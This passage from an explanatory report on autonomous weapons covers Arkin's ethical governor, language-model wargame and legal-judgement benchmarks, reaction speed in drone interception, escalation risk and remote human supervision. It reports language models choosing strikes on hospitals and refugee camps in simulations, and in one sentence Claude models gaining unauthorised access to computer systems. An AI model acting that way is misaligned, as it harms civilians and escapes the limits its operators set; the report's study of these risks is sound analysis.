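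In another demonstration, an enemy convoy has stopped with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack itself, and one obligation requires the aircraft to engage enemy convoys. The search program rejects release points from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It selects one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

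Whether those deaths are acceptable depends on the target's military necessity, which the designers rated from 1 to 5. They used a table to set how much harm each level allowed, from none at level 1 to a high level at 5. The program therefore addresses the easy proportionality problem of how to attack with the least harm, and leaves the hard problem of how much harm a target justifies to whoever enters the rating. It can also miss the least harmful attack, because the published procedure tries the most effective weapon first and stops at the first acceptable result. For a small convoy, the designers assumed that the bomb had a 90% chance of success and a Hellfire missile 20%. Once it found the bomb acceptable, the program would not check whether the missile's much smaller blast could have spared the taxi.

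### The ethical adaptor

The governor works before a shot, while a component called the *ethical adaptor* works afterwards. It keeps a running score that Arkin and his colleagues call guilt, though they add that the robot does not feel anything. After each attack, the robot compares the damage with its own prediction. If the damage is worse than predicted by more than a set margin, the score rises by

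guilt = a × (β − θ)

where β is a weighted sum of the harm done, to which an operator can add criticism, and θ is a threshold set for each robot before the mission. The factor a lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for more important missions.

Arkin and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated unmanned helicopter that carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit after predicting no harm to civilians. Ground troops then report two dead civilians, and the helicopter detects a badly damaged building. Each dead civilian has a weight of 1. Civilian deaths beyond what the target justified have a weight of 50 for each step of misjudgement, and excess damage to buildings has a weight of 25. With a at 0.75 and θ at zero, the calculation is

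0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The score exceeds the limit for bombs, so the adaptor switches them off. The helicopter then attacks a second target with missiles and kills more civilians than predicted. This raises the score to its maximum of 100, and the adaptor switches off the helicopter's remaining weapons. The helicopter can still fly reconnaissance.

These weights are arbitrary placeholders, but they show where the design is lenient. If the robot had foreseen the deaths and the importance of the target had justified them, each would add at most 0.75 points, so it would take more than 130 of them to disarm the robot. A single casualty on its own side would disarm it at once, because such casualties have infinite weight.

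During a mission, the adaptor can only make the robot more cautious. The score never falls, and a weapon that the adaptor has switched off stays off unless an operator overrides it and explicitly accepts responsibility. Arkin and colleagues also planned a review between missions that could add new prohibitions, but they had not built it by the time of the 2016 paper. It is less clear whether rules could also be relaxed between missions, because they say the operator would receive an explanation of "any changes" to the constraints before the next mission and do not limit those changes to stricter rules. The part that exists does not change any rules. It restrains the robot crudely, by switching off weapons after something has gone wrong, and it works only if the robot receives information about the victims.

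### What the simulations supplied

Arkin's team ran all these demonstrations in MissionLab, a simulator for planning and testing robot missions. They show that the governor blocks the attack it should block when given the right statements, but not that a robot could produce those statements itself. The designers supplied the positions of the cemetery and the hospital, the importance of each target and the blast radius of each weapon. They also assumed that the robot could tell combatants from civilians and measure its own uncertainty, which Arkin and colleagues concede was beyond the technology of the time in most situations.

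The main objection to the governor is that it can only be as good as its description of the scene. In the earlier example of the guarded road, the mission rules could be written as an obligation to attack any vehicle that passes the burnt-out bus. If the perception software reports twelve vehicles and sixty combatants, the obligation applies, no prohibition does, and the governor allows fire on the fleeing families. A prohibition against attacking civilians would not help, because the robot has not recognised them as civilians.

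The certainty threshold is meant to catch such mistakes, and it would if the robot were unsure whenever it was wrong. But a governor connected to the "confidently wrong" American targeting program would have received false statements marked as nearly certain.

In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe a scoring method they are developing to measure this weakness, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The method takes a mission such as the attack on the convoy, simulates many variants of it, and records how the weapon senses its targets and reasons about the context. A legal score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means that it barely complies, and higher scores mean that it exceeds the law's requirements. Letters mark abilities beyond what the law requires, such as taking deliberate care to reduce civilian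 deaths. Testing the sensing along with the rules is a clear improvement on the original demonstrations, though a taxi is still easier to recognise in simulation than in the field, where it may be covered in mud.

### Whether programmers can encode the law

Critics also argue that the law of war is too abstract, and its rules too dependent on one another, to be turned into a list. Arkin thinks this exaggerates the difficulty. He told Robohub that his team had mostly used simple logic because the rules are "so explicit in many cases". The governor settles conflicts between rules by always letting a prohibition override an obligation.

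Some rules are explicit, but their exceptions are hard to encode. The law protects hospitals, but a hospital can lose its protection if the enemy fights from it, normally only after the enemy ignores a warning. Even then, the attacker has to weigh the harm to the patients. A programmer therefore has to connect the rule about hospitals to rules about misuse, warnings and proportionality, and each connection requires a new fact about the scene. The robot can look up a hospital's position on a map, but it has to work out for itself whether a man on the roof is a sniper or a repairman.

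Programmers can leave the exceptions out, as the cemetery rule does. A robot with that rule would never attack anyone near a landmark, even a mortar crew firing from behind the gravestones. The rule protects cemetery visitors from the robot, but it gives the enemy a reason to put mortars there and leaves the people under fire without the robot's help. The objection shows that a short list of rules will be too strict or too loose in some places and that a longer list requires much better perception, but it does not show that encoding the rules is impossible.

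Arkin accepts much of this. His list of "daunting problems" in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* includes translating the law into a form that machines can use and telling combatants from civilians.

### Better than soldiers rather than perfect

In his reply, Arkin agrees with Lin and colleagues that a robot should behave better than soldiers do but need not be perfect. He is convinced that this is possible, and he cites surveys of soldiers' conduct to support his low opinion of it. He repeats the familiar points that a robot feels no anger or fear and need not shoot first to save itself, and he expects it to carry better sensors and combine reports from more sources than a person can. It could also watch the soldiers around it and report their crimes.

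People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin also argues that robots need not have this weakness, which he thinks contributed to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The standard is reasonable, but the argument is much stronger for some kinds of harm than for others. Any robot, with or without a governor, would lack many of the human failings that Arkin lists, such as revenge, hatred and pleasure in killing. But civilians also die because someone mistakes them for fighters. Whether robots would make fewer of these mistakes than soldiers depends on perception, which the governor does not improve. Arkin's claim about sensors and combined reports was a forecast when he made it, and the simulations did not test it.

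The public may also want robots to behave better than soldiers. In the survey that opened Arkin's project, 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. Military and policymaking respondents were more willing than the general public and roboticists to accept equal standards. The typical respondent was a Western man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the 66% figure is only a rough guide to wider opinion.

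### Language models as commanders

The governor applies exact rules but can use only the statements it receives. A language model has no fixed list of rules, but it has been trained on a huge amount of text about law, war and ordinary life, so it may connect facts that no programmer listed. Researchers have tested whether this training leads to lawful decisions.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts, 30 with each of three language models. In each run, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country each turn from a menu of 30. The menu included diplomacy, strikes on military targets, and strikes on purely civilian targets, including a refugee camp and a hospital. Gemini 2.5 chose at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and LLaMA 3.1 in 66.7%.

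LLaMA averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per run. That is about 1.4% of the maximum of 252 actions that the six countries can take in a run, but an army would hardly accept one deliberate attack on a refugee camp in a hundred decisions. The average expected casualties from the models' strikes on civilian or dual-use targets (those that serve both civilians and the military, such as railway stations) rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall used off-the-shelf models in the role of governments, so the results are weak evidence of how a specialised system that controls one robot would behave.

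*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that comes closer to battlefield decisions. It gave nine models 136 written scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model played a commander and had to draft a plan. Three language models graded the plans using legal checklists written by military lawyers. The tests ran in January and February 2026. In the table, "noticed" is the share of applicable legal limits that the model mentioned, and "lawful" is the share of legal tests that its plans passed.

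| Model | Noticed | Lawful | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.3% | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 75.4% | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.1% | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.2% | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 28.7% | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

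The small differences among the top scores deserve little weight. Three of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, also did the grading. On 27 sample cases, each agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time, so grading errors could account for much of the gap between 92% and 85%, but not for the drop to below 40% for the three small models.

Software that scores 92% could still commit a violation on a long mission, which may involve many legal decisions. If each decision carried an independent 8% risk of a violation, the chance of getting through ten of them lawfully would be 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%. The true risk per decision could be much lower, because real missions would also include easier decisions than these scenarios, which were built around dilemmas such as human shields.

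Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly broke the law because they failed to identify that a rule applied. Of the nine models, those that mentioned more of the legal limits broke fewer of them. Recognition was again a problem, even though the models received the facts in writing. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and attacks on protected sites 27%. The leading models mainly misjudged proportionality in complicated cases, while the small ones frequently approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

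Asking models to reason step by step before answering raised the share of lawful decisions by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points in the five models that could do so, and brought Claude Opus 4.6's share to 94.5%.

Models that refused more often did not necessarily have better legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 but did worse on the scenarios it answered. The three leading commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet region. The researchers had removed the names of countries, so the models presumably recognised the conflicts from other details.

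### Missing reports and small computers

The results got worse when the researchers removed or altered information, as often happens in war. They scored each plan from 0 to 1 for its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of its own troops, which measures tactical skill rather than lawfulness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 with 40% of it missing and 0.52 with 60% missing. When conflicting reports replaced 40% of the information, it scored 0.48.

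How the models failed matters more than their scores. When the terrain and the position of civilians were hidden, they often just compared the number of troops on each side. When reports contradicted each other, they tended to pick one arbitrarily and ignore the other. They did not consistently become cautious or ask for clarification. Ignoring a contradictory report closely resembles the human weakness that Arkin hoped robots would not have. He had rule-based software in mind, but the finding shows that a lack of emotions is not enough to keep a machine from having the same problem.

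The large models are also hard to use on robots because they run in data centres, and jamming can cut the radio link to them. The three small models can run on board. Li and colleagues tested them on a gaming laptop as a stand-in for a military computer, and they took 27 to 31 seconds to reach a decision, against a target of five seconds. *Quantization*, which stores the numbers in a model less precisely to save memory and time, reduced this to between 17 and 20 seconds at the strongest setting, but it also cut the share of lawful decisions to between 7.5% and 14.5%. Robots that had lost contact would therefore have had the worst software, although they most need independent judgement.

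These figures describe models from early 2026 or before. Newer models have since replaced the leaders, so current ones may well do better. Both tests used written descriptions, but a robot would need a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, and it would have to interpret the scene correctly before it could apply the law. High scores on written scenarios would not show that it could interpret the scene.

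An engineer could combine the two approaches by letting a language model interpret the scene and keeping Arkin's prohibitions as fixed code. The governor could then stop some unlawful proposals, such as a strike on a hospital whose coordinates it has stored, but it could not correct the error if the model described a family as an enemy squad.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic made the model that scored highest in *WARBENCH*, but its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* on 26 February 2026 that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". (The Department of War is the US administration's name for the Department of Defense.) He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons could not exercise the critical judgement of professional troops, and that the necessary safeguards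 did not yet exist.

The company wanted to keep only two uses out of its contracts: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. According to Amodei, the department already used Claude extensively for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. The company had offered to work with the department to make these systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

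According to Amodei, the department replied that it would contract only with AI companies that agreed to "any lawful use" and removed these safeguards. It threatened to drop Anthropic from its systems, to label the company a "supply chain risk", and to force the safeguards' removal under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. Anthropic refused the department's demands.

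The two sides were partly arguing about different things. "Any lawful use" concerns who decides what the military may do with a product, and a government has a serious case for not leaving that decision to a supplier. Amodei's claim about reliability is technical, and its truth doesn't depend on who has the authority to decide. The claim applies only to frontier AI models, not to older automatic weapons such as the Phalanx.

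His statement contains no test results, so it is weaker evidence than a trial. It is still some evidence, because the company knows its models well and risked losing a large customer, although it also has a reputation for caution to protect. *WARBENCH* also supports his statement. Anthropic later provided less direct support when it reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Those incidents did not involve weapons, but an armed robot would also have to stay within the limits its operators set.

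## What faster reactions gain and what they cost

The small language models in *WARBENCH* took about half a minute to reach a decision, which is longer than a soldier under fire usually has. The claim that robots react faster than people is about much simpler, reflex-like software. Some threats require a reaction that fast, but in other tasks the time saved makes little difference.

### The parts of a reaction

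A reaction has four parts, and their durations add up:

T = t(sense) + t(decide) + t(transmit) + t(act)

A robot's reaction time includes sensing a change, deciding how to respond, sending data between the robot and whoever decides, and moving a motor, rudder or turret. With a camera that records 30 pictures a second, a change can take up to 33 milliseconds to show up in a picture. Autonomy can shorten the decision and remove the transmission, but a heavy turret still takes time to turn.

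The transmission delay depends on the link. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, so the video takes about a quarter of a second to reach a distant operator, and the operator's command takes just as long to return. Compressing the video adds further delay. A pilot standing near the drone has almost no transmission delay, and a soldier at the gun has none.

*(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), a paper on driverless racing cars, collects human reaction times from earlier experiments. The drone figures come from *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), by Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, who built an autonomous racing drone called Swift. The last column shows how far a missile flying at 300 metres a second would travel during each reaction time.

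| Who or what reacts | Task | Reaction time | Missile travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Responding while driving | 600–700 ms | 180–210 m |
| Ordinary participants | Pressing a button at a visual signal | 370 ms | 111 m |
| Elite racing drivers | Pressing a button at a visual signal | 330 ms | 99 m |
| Expert drone pilots | Steering by remote control | 220 ms | 66 m |
| Swift | Steering itself | 40 ms | 12 m |

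The drone pilots are not necessarily quicker than the racing drivers, because the tasks differ and pilots who know the track can expect the next gate. But the last two rows describe the same sport, in which the machine reacts more than five times as fast as the human pilots.

### Racing drones against human champions

Drone racing comes close to a controlled experiment because people and software fly nearly identical aircraft round the same gates. Kaufmann and colleagues gave three champions a week to practise on a track designed by a professional pilot, then raced them against the autonomous system Swift. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. It left the starting podium 120 ms sooner on average and took tighter turns. Its camera took 30 pictures a second, against 120 for the pilots' cameras, but it also had motion sensors, whereas the pilots could not feel their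 drones accelerate.

Of the ten races Swift lost, it hit a gate in four, collided with its opponent in four, and was slower in only two. The software had no information about the other drone and always aimed for the fastest expected time, while the human pilots could slow down to avoid a crash when they had a clear lead. The pilots could also carry on after a collision and cope with changes in lighting that could make Swift fail.

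Swift's developers had used an external tracking system to collect training data. In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology won a tournament in Abu Dhabi without one, using a drone with a single camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone's control software ran 500 times a second and that the drone completed the two-lap course in as little as 16.56 seconds. Two human pilots took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds in a placement race.

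The Delft drone beat three world champions in a row, but none of them recorded a finishing time against it, and in the final neither did the drone. The results depended on crashes as well as speed. The team had trained several versions of the software, and the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable version completed 88.4% of its 43 flights but needed about 23 seconds, slower than those two pilots. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, the Delft drone came third because it could not avoid the others.

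The human champion MinChan Kim won the rematch in January 2026 against an autonomous drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. DroneDJ (2026) reports that each had won four races when the drone clipped a gate in the decider and could not recover. City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), which carries the organisers' press release, adds that the institute's team also set the fastest autonomous lap. Software and the best pilots are therefore about level over a whole race, even though software reacts much faster. *On Your Own* (2025), another study of racing drones, still lists mixed races between people and robots as an unsolved problem.

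### Ten seconds or a third of a second

The time before impact is distance divided by speed. A ship that detects a missile 3 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, has 10 seconds. If the ship's gun must destroy the missile at least 500 metres away to keep most of the fragments off the deck, that leaves 8.3 seconds. If the gun takes 1.5 seconds to turn and must fire for 2 seconds, and the bullets take 0.5 seconds to reach the missile, 4.3 seconds remain for detecting the missile and deciding to shoot.

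That is barely enough time for a person. ARI cites research, including a laboratory study of people in automated cars, which suggests that people need at least three seconds to grasp a situation even minimally, and that their grasp keeps improving until about seven seconds. An alert operator might manage one missile, but would have only about two seconds for each if two arrived together. A missile flying at 900 metres a second would reach the 500-metre mark in 2.8 seconds, and the gun needs four seconds to do its work, so the ship would have to detect the missile further out.

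Only an automatic system can intercept a rocket fired at a vehicle from 100 metres away. At 300 metres a second, the rocket arrives in a third of a second. Even a crew member waiting for the flash with a thumb on a button would press it at about the moment of impact. Remote control would be slower still, because a geostationary satellite link alone takes more than a third of a second.

With these weapons, people have to decide earlier. A crew chooses when to switch the system on and which directions it may fire in, based on who else is nearby. The machine then applies those choices to whatever arrives.

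### The record of automatic defences

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that the US Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, two larger air defence systems, have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm their operators. Crews can return both to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. CNAS also blames the *Vincennes* disaster on human overload, because the crew was dealing with gunboats and a suspected air threat at once. It argues that better automatic data processing might have saved the 290 people on the airliner.

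Two attacks on American warships show the value of the Phalanx gun's automatic response. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx was on standby. In January 2024 the destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx in the Red Sea to shoot down a cruise missile that had come within about a mile. At 300 metres a second, the missile would have hit roughly five seconds later.

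The accidents have mostly involved an unsuitable target or someone else in the line of fire. During an exercise in 1989, the Phalanx on the American ship *El Paso* hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell. Some rounds struck the bridge of another ship, the *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer. In 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse missiles, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

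In June 1996 an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* when the ship's Phalanx gun shot down the aircraft instead of the target. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that the weather was clear and that the gun fired 50 rounds a second. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the *Yugiri* picked them up within minutes.

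A common account blames an officer who gave the order to fire too early. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on unofficial sources, puts the aircraft's speed at 340 knots and the target 5.5 to 6 kilometres behind it. At that speed, the target was more than 30 seconds behind. The gun needed only a few seconds, so the crew could have let the aircraft pass before firing. If the common account is right, the officer did not use the extra time that the gun's speed allowed.

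Vehicle protection systems have a shorter public record. Israel's Trophy, which detects an incoming rocket by radar and fires a burst of small projectiles at it, made its first combat interception in 2011, near Gaza. Armies publish little about misses and injuries, so its success rate is hard to judge. The Soviet Drozd of the 1980s worked similarly and endangered infantry walking beside the tank. Soldiers often accompany tanks on foot in towns, so the danger to bystanders is worse on land than at sea.

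### Interceptor drones over Ukraine

The largest current test of fast reactions is the defence of Ukrainian cities against Russian attack drones. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* puts the top speed of the propeller-driven Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, at about 185 kilometres an hour. Ukraine learned to ram them with small interceptor drones, which typically cost around $2,300. By June 2026 interceptors were bringing down about half of the incoming drones, up from 10% over the winter, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones*.

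Russia responded with jet-powered drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, which can reach 500 and 600 kilometres an hour. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts around 350 launches of jet drones in June and 1,500 in July. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026) reports that the faster drones can leave Ukraine's mobile gun crews as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute. A drone three times as fast would cut a minute only to 20 seconds, so the six-second cases presumably also involve late detection. Placing a radar further forward might recover the time lost to late detection, which firing faster would not do.

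An interceptor can chase a jet drone or meet it head-on. Marc Lange, who says he tests interceptors, calculates that in a head-on meeting, a Geran-4 cruising at 400 kilometres an hour and an interceptor flying at 250 approach each other at 650, or about 180 metres a second. The pilot has to hit an area of half a square metre. The gap shrinks by 40 metres in the 220 ms an expert pilot needs to react, and would shrink by about seven in Swift's 40 ms. If jamming cut the video for the final half-second, a remote pilot would be blind for the last 90 metres. Software on the interceptor therefore helps with both the high closing speed and the loss of the radio link.

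In a chase the pilot has more time but the interceptor needs more speed, so the engine is the limit and quicker decisions would hardly help. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* cites a rule that an interceptor should be at least 25% faster than its target. If the target flies at 300 kilometres an hour, an interceptor flying at 310 would take 12 minutes to close a gap of two kilometres, and the target would cover 60 kilometres in that time. At 375 kilometres an hour, which is 25% faster than the target, the interceptor would take about a minute and a half.

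Ukrainian engineers are automating the final stage of interception. According to Zoria's *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone* (2026), the upgraded Zirka interceptor, which has shot down a jet drone, detects, tracks and steers towards its target, while the crew mostly manages the closing speed. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) describes more than a dozen AI-guided gun turrets near Kyiv that fire at jet drones on their final approach. Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former brigade commander, told Euromaidan Press in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that operators will get less and less time "until automation becomes a requirement".

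Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet drones has risen quickly. President Zelensky reported that Ukraine intercepted about 55% of the 2,730 launched in September. In one week of November the rate was 77%, compared with 91% for other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). Ukraine's commander-in-chief told reporters that the rate had reached 80% by 6 December, compared with 95 to 100% for the slower Shaheds (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

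These are official wartime figures, and they don't isolate the effect of automation. The commander credited F-16 fighters, which have pilots on board, with 40% of the jet drones shot down. The gap between slow and fast targets is still good evidence that having less time to react reduces interceptions.

Interceptors can also identify targets more easily than a robot on a street can. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in 2022, and few harmless objects fly towards Kyiv at 500 kilometres an hour. The exceptions include those F-16s, so an interceptor that chose its own targets would still have to recognise friendly aircraft.

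### Using speed to wait

Defenders of military robots argue that fast reactions can also make a weapon more restrained. An incoming missile may travel 1,200 metres in the four seconds a slower system needs to decide, so that system has to start deciding while the missile is further away. A system that decides instantly can spend those four seconds collecting data, and may find that the supposed missile is turning away or sending a friendly identification signal.

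The gain is much smaller at a checkpoint. Suppose a car approaches at 15 metres a second and the guard must fire, if at all, before it comes within 30 metres. A soldier with a driver's reaction time of 650 ms has to decide when the car is about 40 metres away. A robot with Swift's reaction time of 40 ms can wait until the car is just under 31 metres away. In the extra 0.6 seconds, the robot is unlikely to learn why a driver has not braked, but it might see that the driver has begun to brake, which could have saved a family like the one in Tal Afar.

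A robot can wait much longer if nobody minds losing it, but that advantage comes from its being expendable, not from its speed.

A person takes several seconds to understand a scene, so a machine would save far more than 0.6 seconds if its software could reach the same understanding. But Swift's 40 ms measures how quickly it steers through gates whose positions it knows. An equally fast check for "vehicle approaching" would not answer the question the soldier is considering.

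A better use of speed is to let software handle the tracking and aiming so that the operator has more time to decide whether to fire. Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that for many weapons a person could authorise each target without much delay, because homing missiles already steer themselves. An army could also use the saved time to attack more targets, and in a war it would often want to.

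### Errors at machine speed

Scharre compares weapons by their *damage potential*, the harm a malfunctioning system could do before a person corrects it. In the simplest case,

harm = attacks per second × harm per attack × seconds until correction

A faster weapon increases the first factor, while the third depends mostly on people. A gun firing 50 rounds a second would fire about 170 rounds at the wrong target if its supervisor needed three seconds to understand what was happening and a third of a second to press the stop button. Scharre compares such supervision to handing a distracted passenger the steering wheel of a self-driving car at motorway speed, which he calls "the illusion of control".

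ARI proposes a US law that would give a person at least five seconds before any autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the delay when a mission required it, and defences that could not work with the delay would be exempt. The exemption is necessary because a missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. A robot hunting vehicles or people would usually lose little by waiting five seconds. Five seconds would be only a minimum, since a person may need much longer to understand a crowded street.

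Speed becomes more dangerous when many machines share a fault. If 1,000 identical robots each had a 1% chance of misreading a certain situation, and their errors were independent, about ten would fail. If they all ran the same software and the error depended on something they all met at once, there would be a 99% chance that none failed and a 1% chance that all 1,000 did. The average number of failures is ten in both cases, but an army could survive ten failures much more easily than 1,000.

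Scharre recounts one such shared failure, in which eight F-22 fighters on their first Pacific deployment lost their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. The pilots aboard brought the aircraft home. Soldiers with the same training also make similar mistakes, but rarely at the same time. However, engineers who find a fault in a shared design can correct it in every machine.

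### When automated systems respond to each other

A single error may also provoke a response from the enemy's machines. Suppose each side answers an attack with one that is 10% stronger. After 50 responses, the attacks would be 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as strong as the first. If commanders took ten minutes over each response, this would take more than eight hours, and someone would probably call the other side in that time. If machines responded every second, it would take less than a minute, leaving no chance to change the rules for responding. The escalation comes from those rules, since if each response were 10% weaker than the last, the exchange would die out at either speed.

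Scharre's main real-world example comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 an automated program took 20 minutes to complete a sale that would normally have taken several hours. Other trading programs reacted to it, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% within minutes. The causes remain disputed, and American prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash through manipulation. Competing firms do not show each other their programs, and neither do opposing armies, so nobody can test beforehand how the programs will interact.

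Stock exchanges have since introduced automatic "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015 they triggered more than 1,000 times. In a war, no equivalent authority can halt both sides. An army can limit how much its own weapons may fire without fresh approval, but the enemy may not do the same.

There is little direct evidence from wargames. In 2020 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a game in which people played governments and commanders in an East Asian crisis, with autonomous weapons on both sides. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and they used that choice to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Because the game was exploratory and the weapons were imagined, it shows one way escalation could happen but not how likely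 it is.

Expected casualties also rose over time in Drinkall's simulations with language models. The models took turns, so no side gained anything by reacting faster, and the results are therefore evidence about the models' choices rather than the effects of speed.

The risk also depends on what the weapons can reach. Two warships with Phalanx guns could sail past each other without exchanging fire, because each gun fires only at fast objects coming towards its own ship. But if two fleets of long-range drones automatically attacked the source of any fire, a single false alarm could start an exchange.

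### Where speed helps

Speed helps most when the threat is fast, the sensors can identify it, and people have decided in advance how to respond. Incoming missiles, rockets and jet drones usually meet these conditions. So does steering a drone over the last few hundred metres, if someone has chosen the right target. CNAS describes an American missile, LOCAAS, that did not meet them. It could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack whatever matched its list of targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because officials feared unintended attacks as the search grew longer or wider.

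Judging intent can require information that is not in the sensor data. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to respond. He reasoned that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of five missiles, and correctly reported a malfunction. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds, and a faster computer would only have passed it on sooner.

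In other cases the information exists but arrives slowly. A soldier who wants to surrender may need five seconds to put down his rifle, leave his trench and raise his hands. A robot that reacts in 40 ms has to wait those five seconds just as a person would. If it fires in the first second, its speed has made it more dangerous.

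## Whether a distant human can supply the missing awareness

The most common remedy for a robot's poor judgement is to keep a person in charge of it. A person *in the loop* approves each attack, while under supervised autonomy a person *on the loop* monitors the robot and can intervene. Both arrangements assume that the person understands the situation better than the robot, although most of what a distant operator knows may come from the robot's own sensors.

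### What reaches the operator

A soldier at a checkpoint can take in roughly half the horizon at once. A robot's camera might cover 60 degrees, a sixth of the full circle. At 100 metres, that view is about 115 metres wide, so a person half a metre wide is about six pixels wide in a picture 1,280 pixels across. Zooming in to 10 degrees makes the person about 37 pixels wide, but then the operator cannot see the other 97% of the circle.

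The operator also loses sound and touch, unless the robot carries extra sensors. A driver on board would feel a vehicle start to tip or its tracks start to slip. A soldier on the spot can hear which direction a shout came from and whether it sounded angry or frightened.

A weak radio link forces the software to send fewer or coarser images. At five images a second, a car travelling at 15 metres a second moves three metres between one image and the next. Delay also hurts the operator's performance. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993), MacKenzie and Ware had people move a pointer to targets on a screen. When the pointer lagged 225 milliseconds behind the hand, the movements took 64% longer and the error rate more than tripled. Steering a robot is a different task, but a satellite link can easily add more delay than that.

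Armies would also like one person to run several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), estimated how many a person can handle as

N = NT/IT + 1

where NT (neglect time) is how long a robot can work usefully without attention, and IT (interaction time) is how long the operator needs to attend to it. If a robot can drive alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one person can manage four. If the operator also needs ten seconds each time to work out where that robot is, the number falls to three. These are averages, and in an ambush all the robots may need attention at once.

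### How long operators spend getting their bearings

In *"Where Am I?"* (2004), Yanco and Drury studied people steering a robot through a mock disaster site. The operators spent about 30% of their time solely on finding out where the robot was and what surrounded it, even though the interface was designed to help with this.

*Moonlight in Miami* (2004), by Burke, Murphy and colleagues, covers a 16-hour rescue exercise with remotely controlled robots. The researchers recorded and classified what the operators said to their teams. The operators spent significantly more time gathering information about the robot and its surroundings than navigating, and had trouble relating the robot's view to their understanding of the site. They made up for this by asking team members who were there, which a military operator cannot do if the robot has replaced the only soldiers on a road.

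Both studies are more than 20 years old and involved rescue robots, so the 30% is only a rough guide to a military robot in 2026. Wider-angle cameras and automatic maps should have reduced it since then, but gunfire and jamming, which the rescue robots did not face, could increase it.

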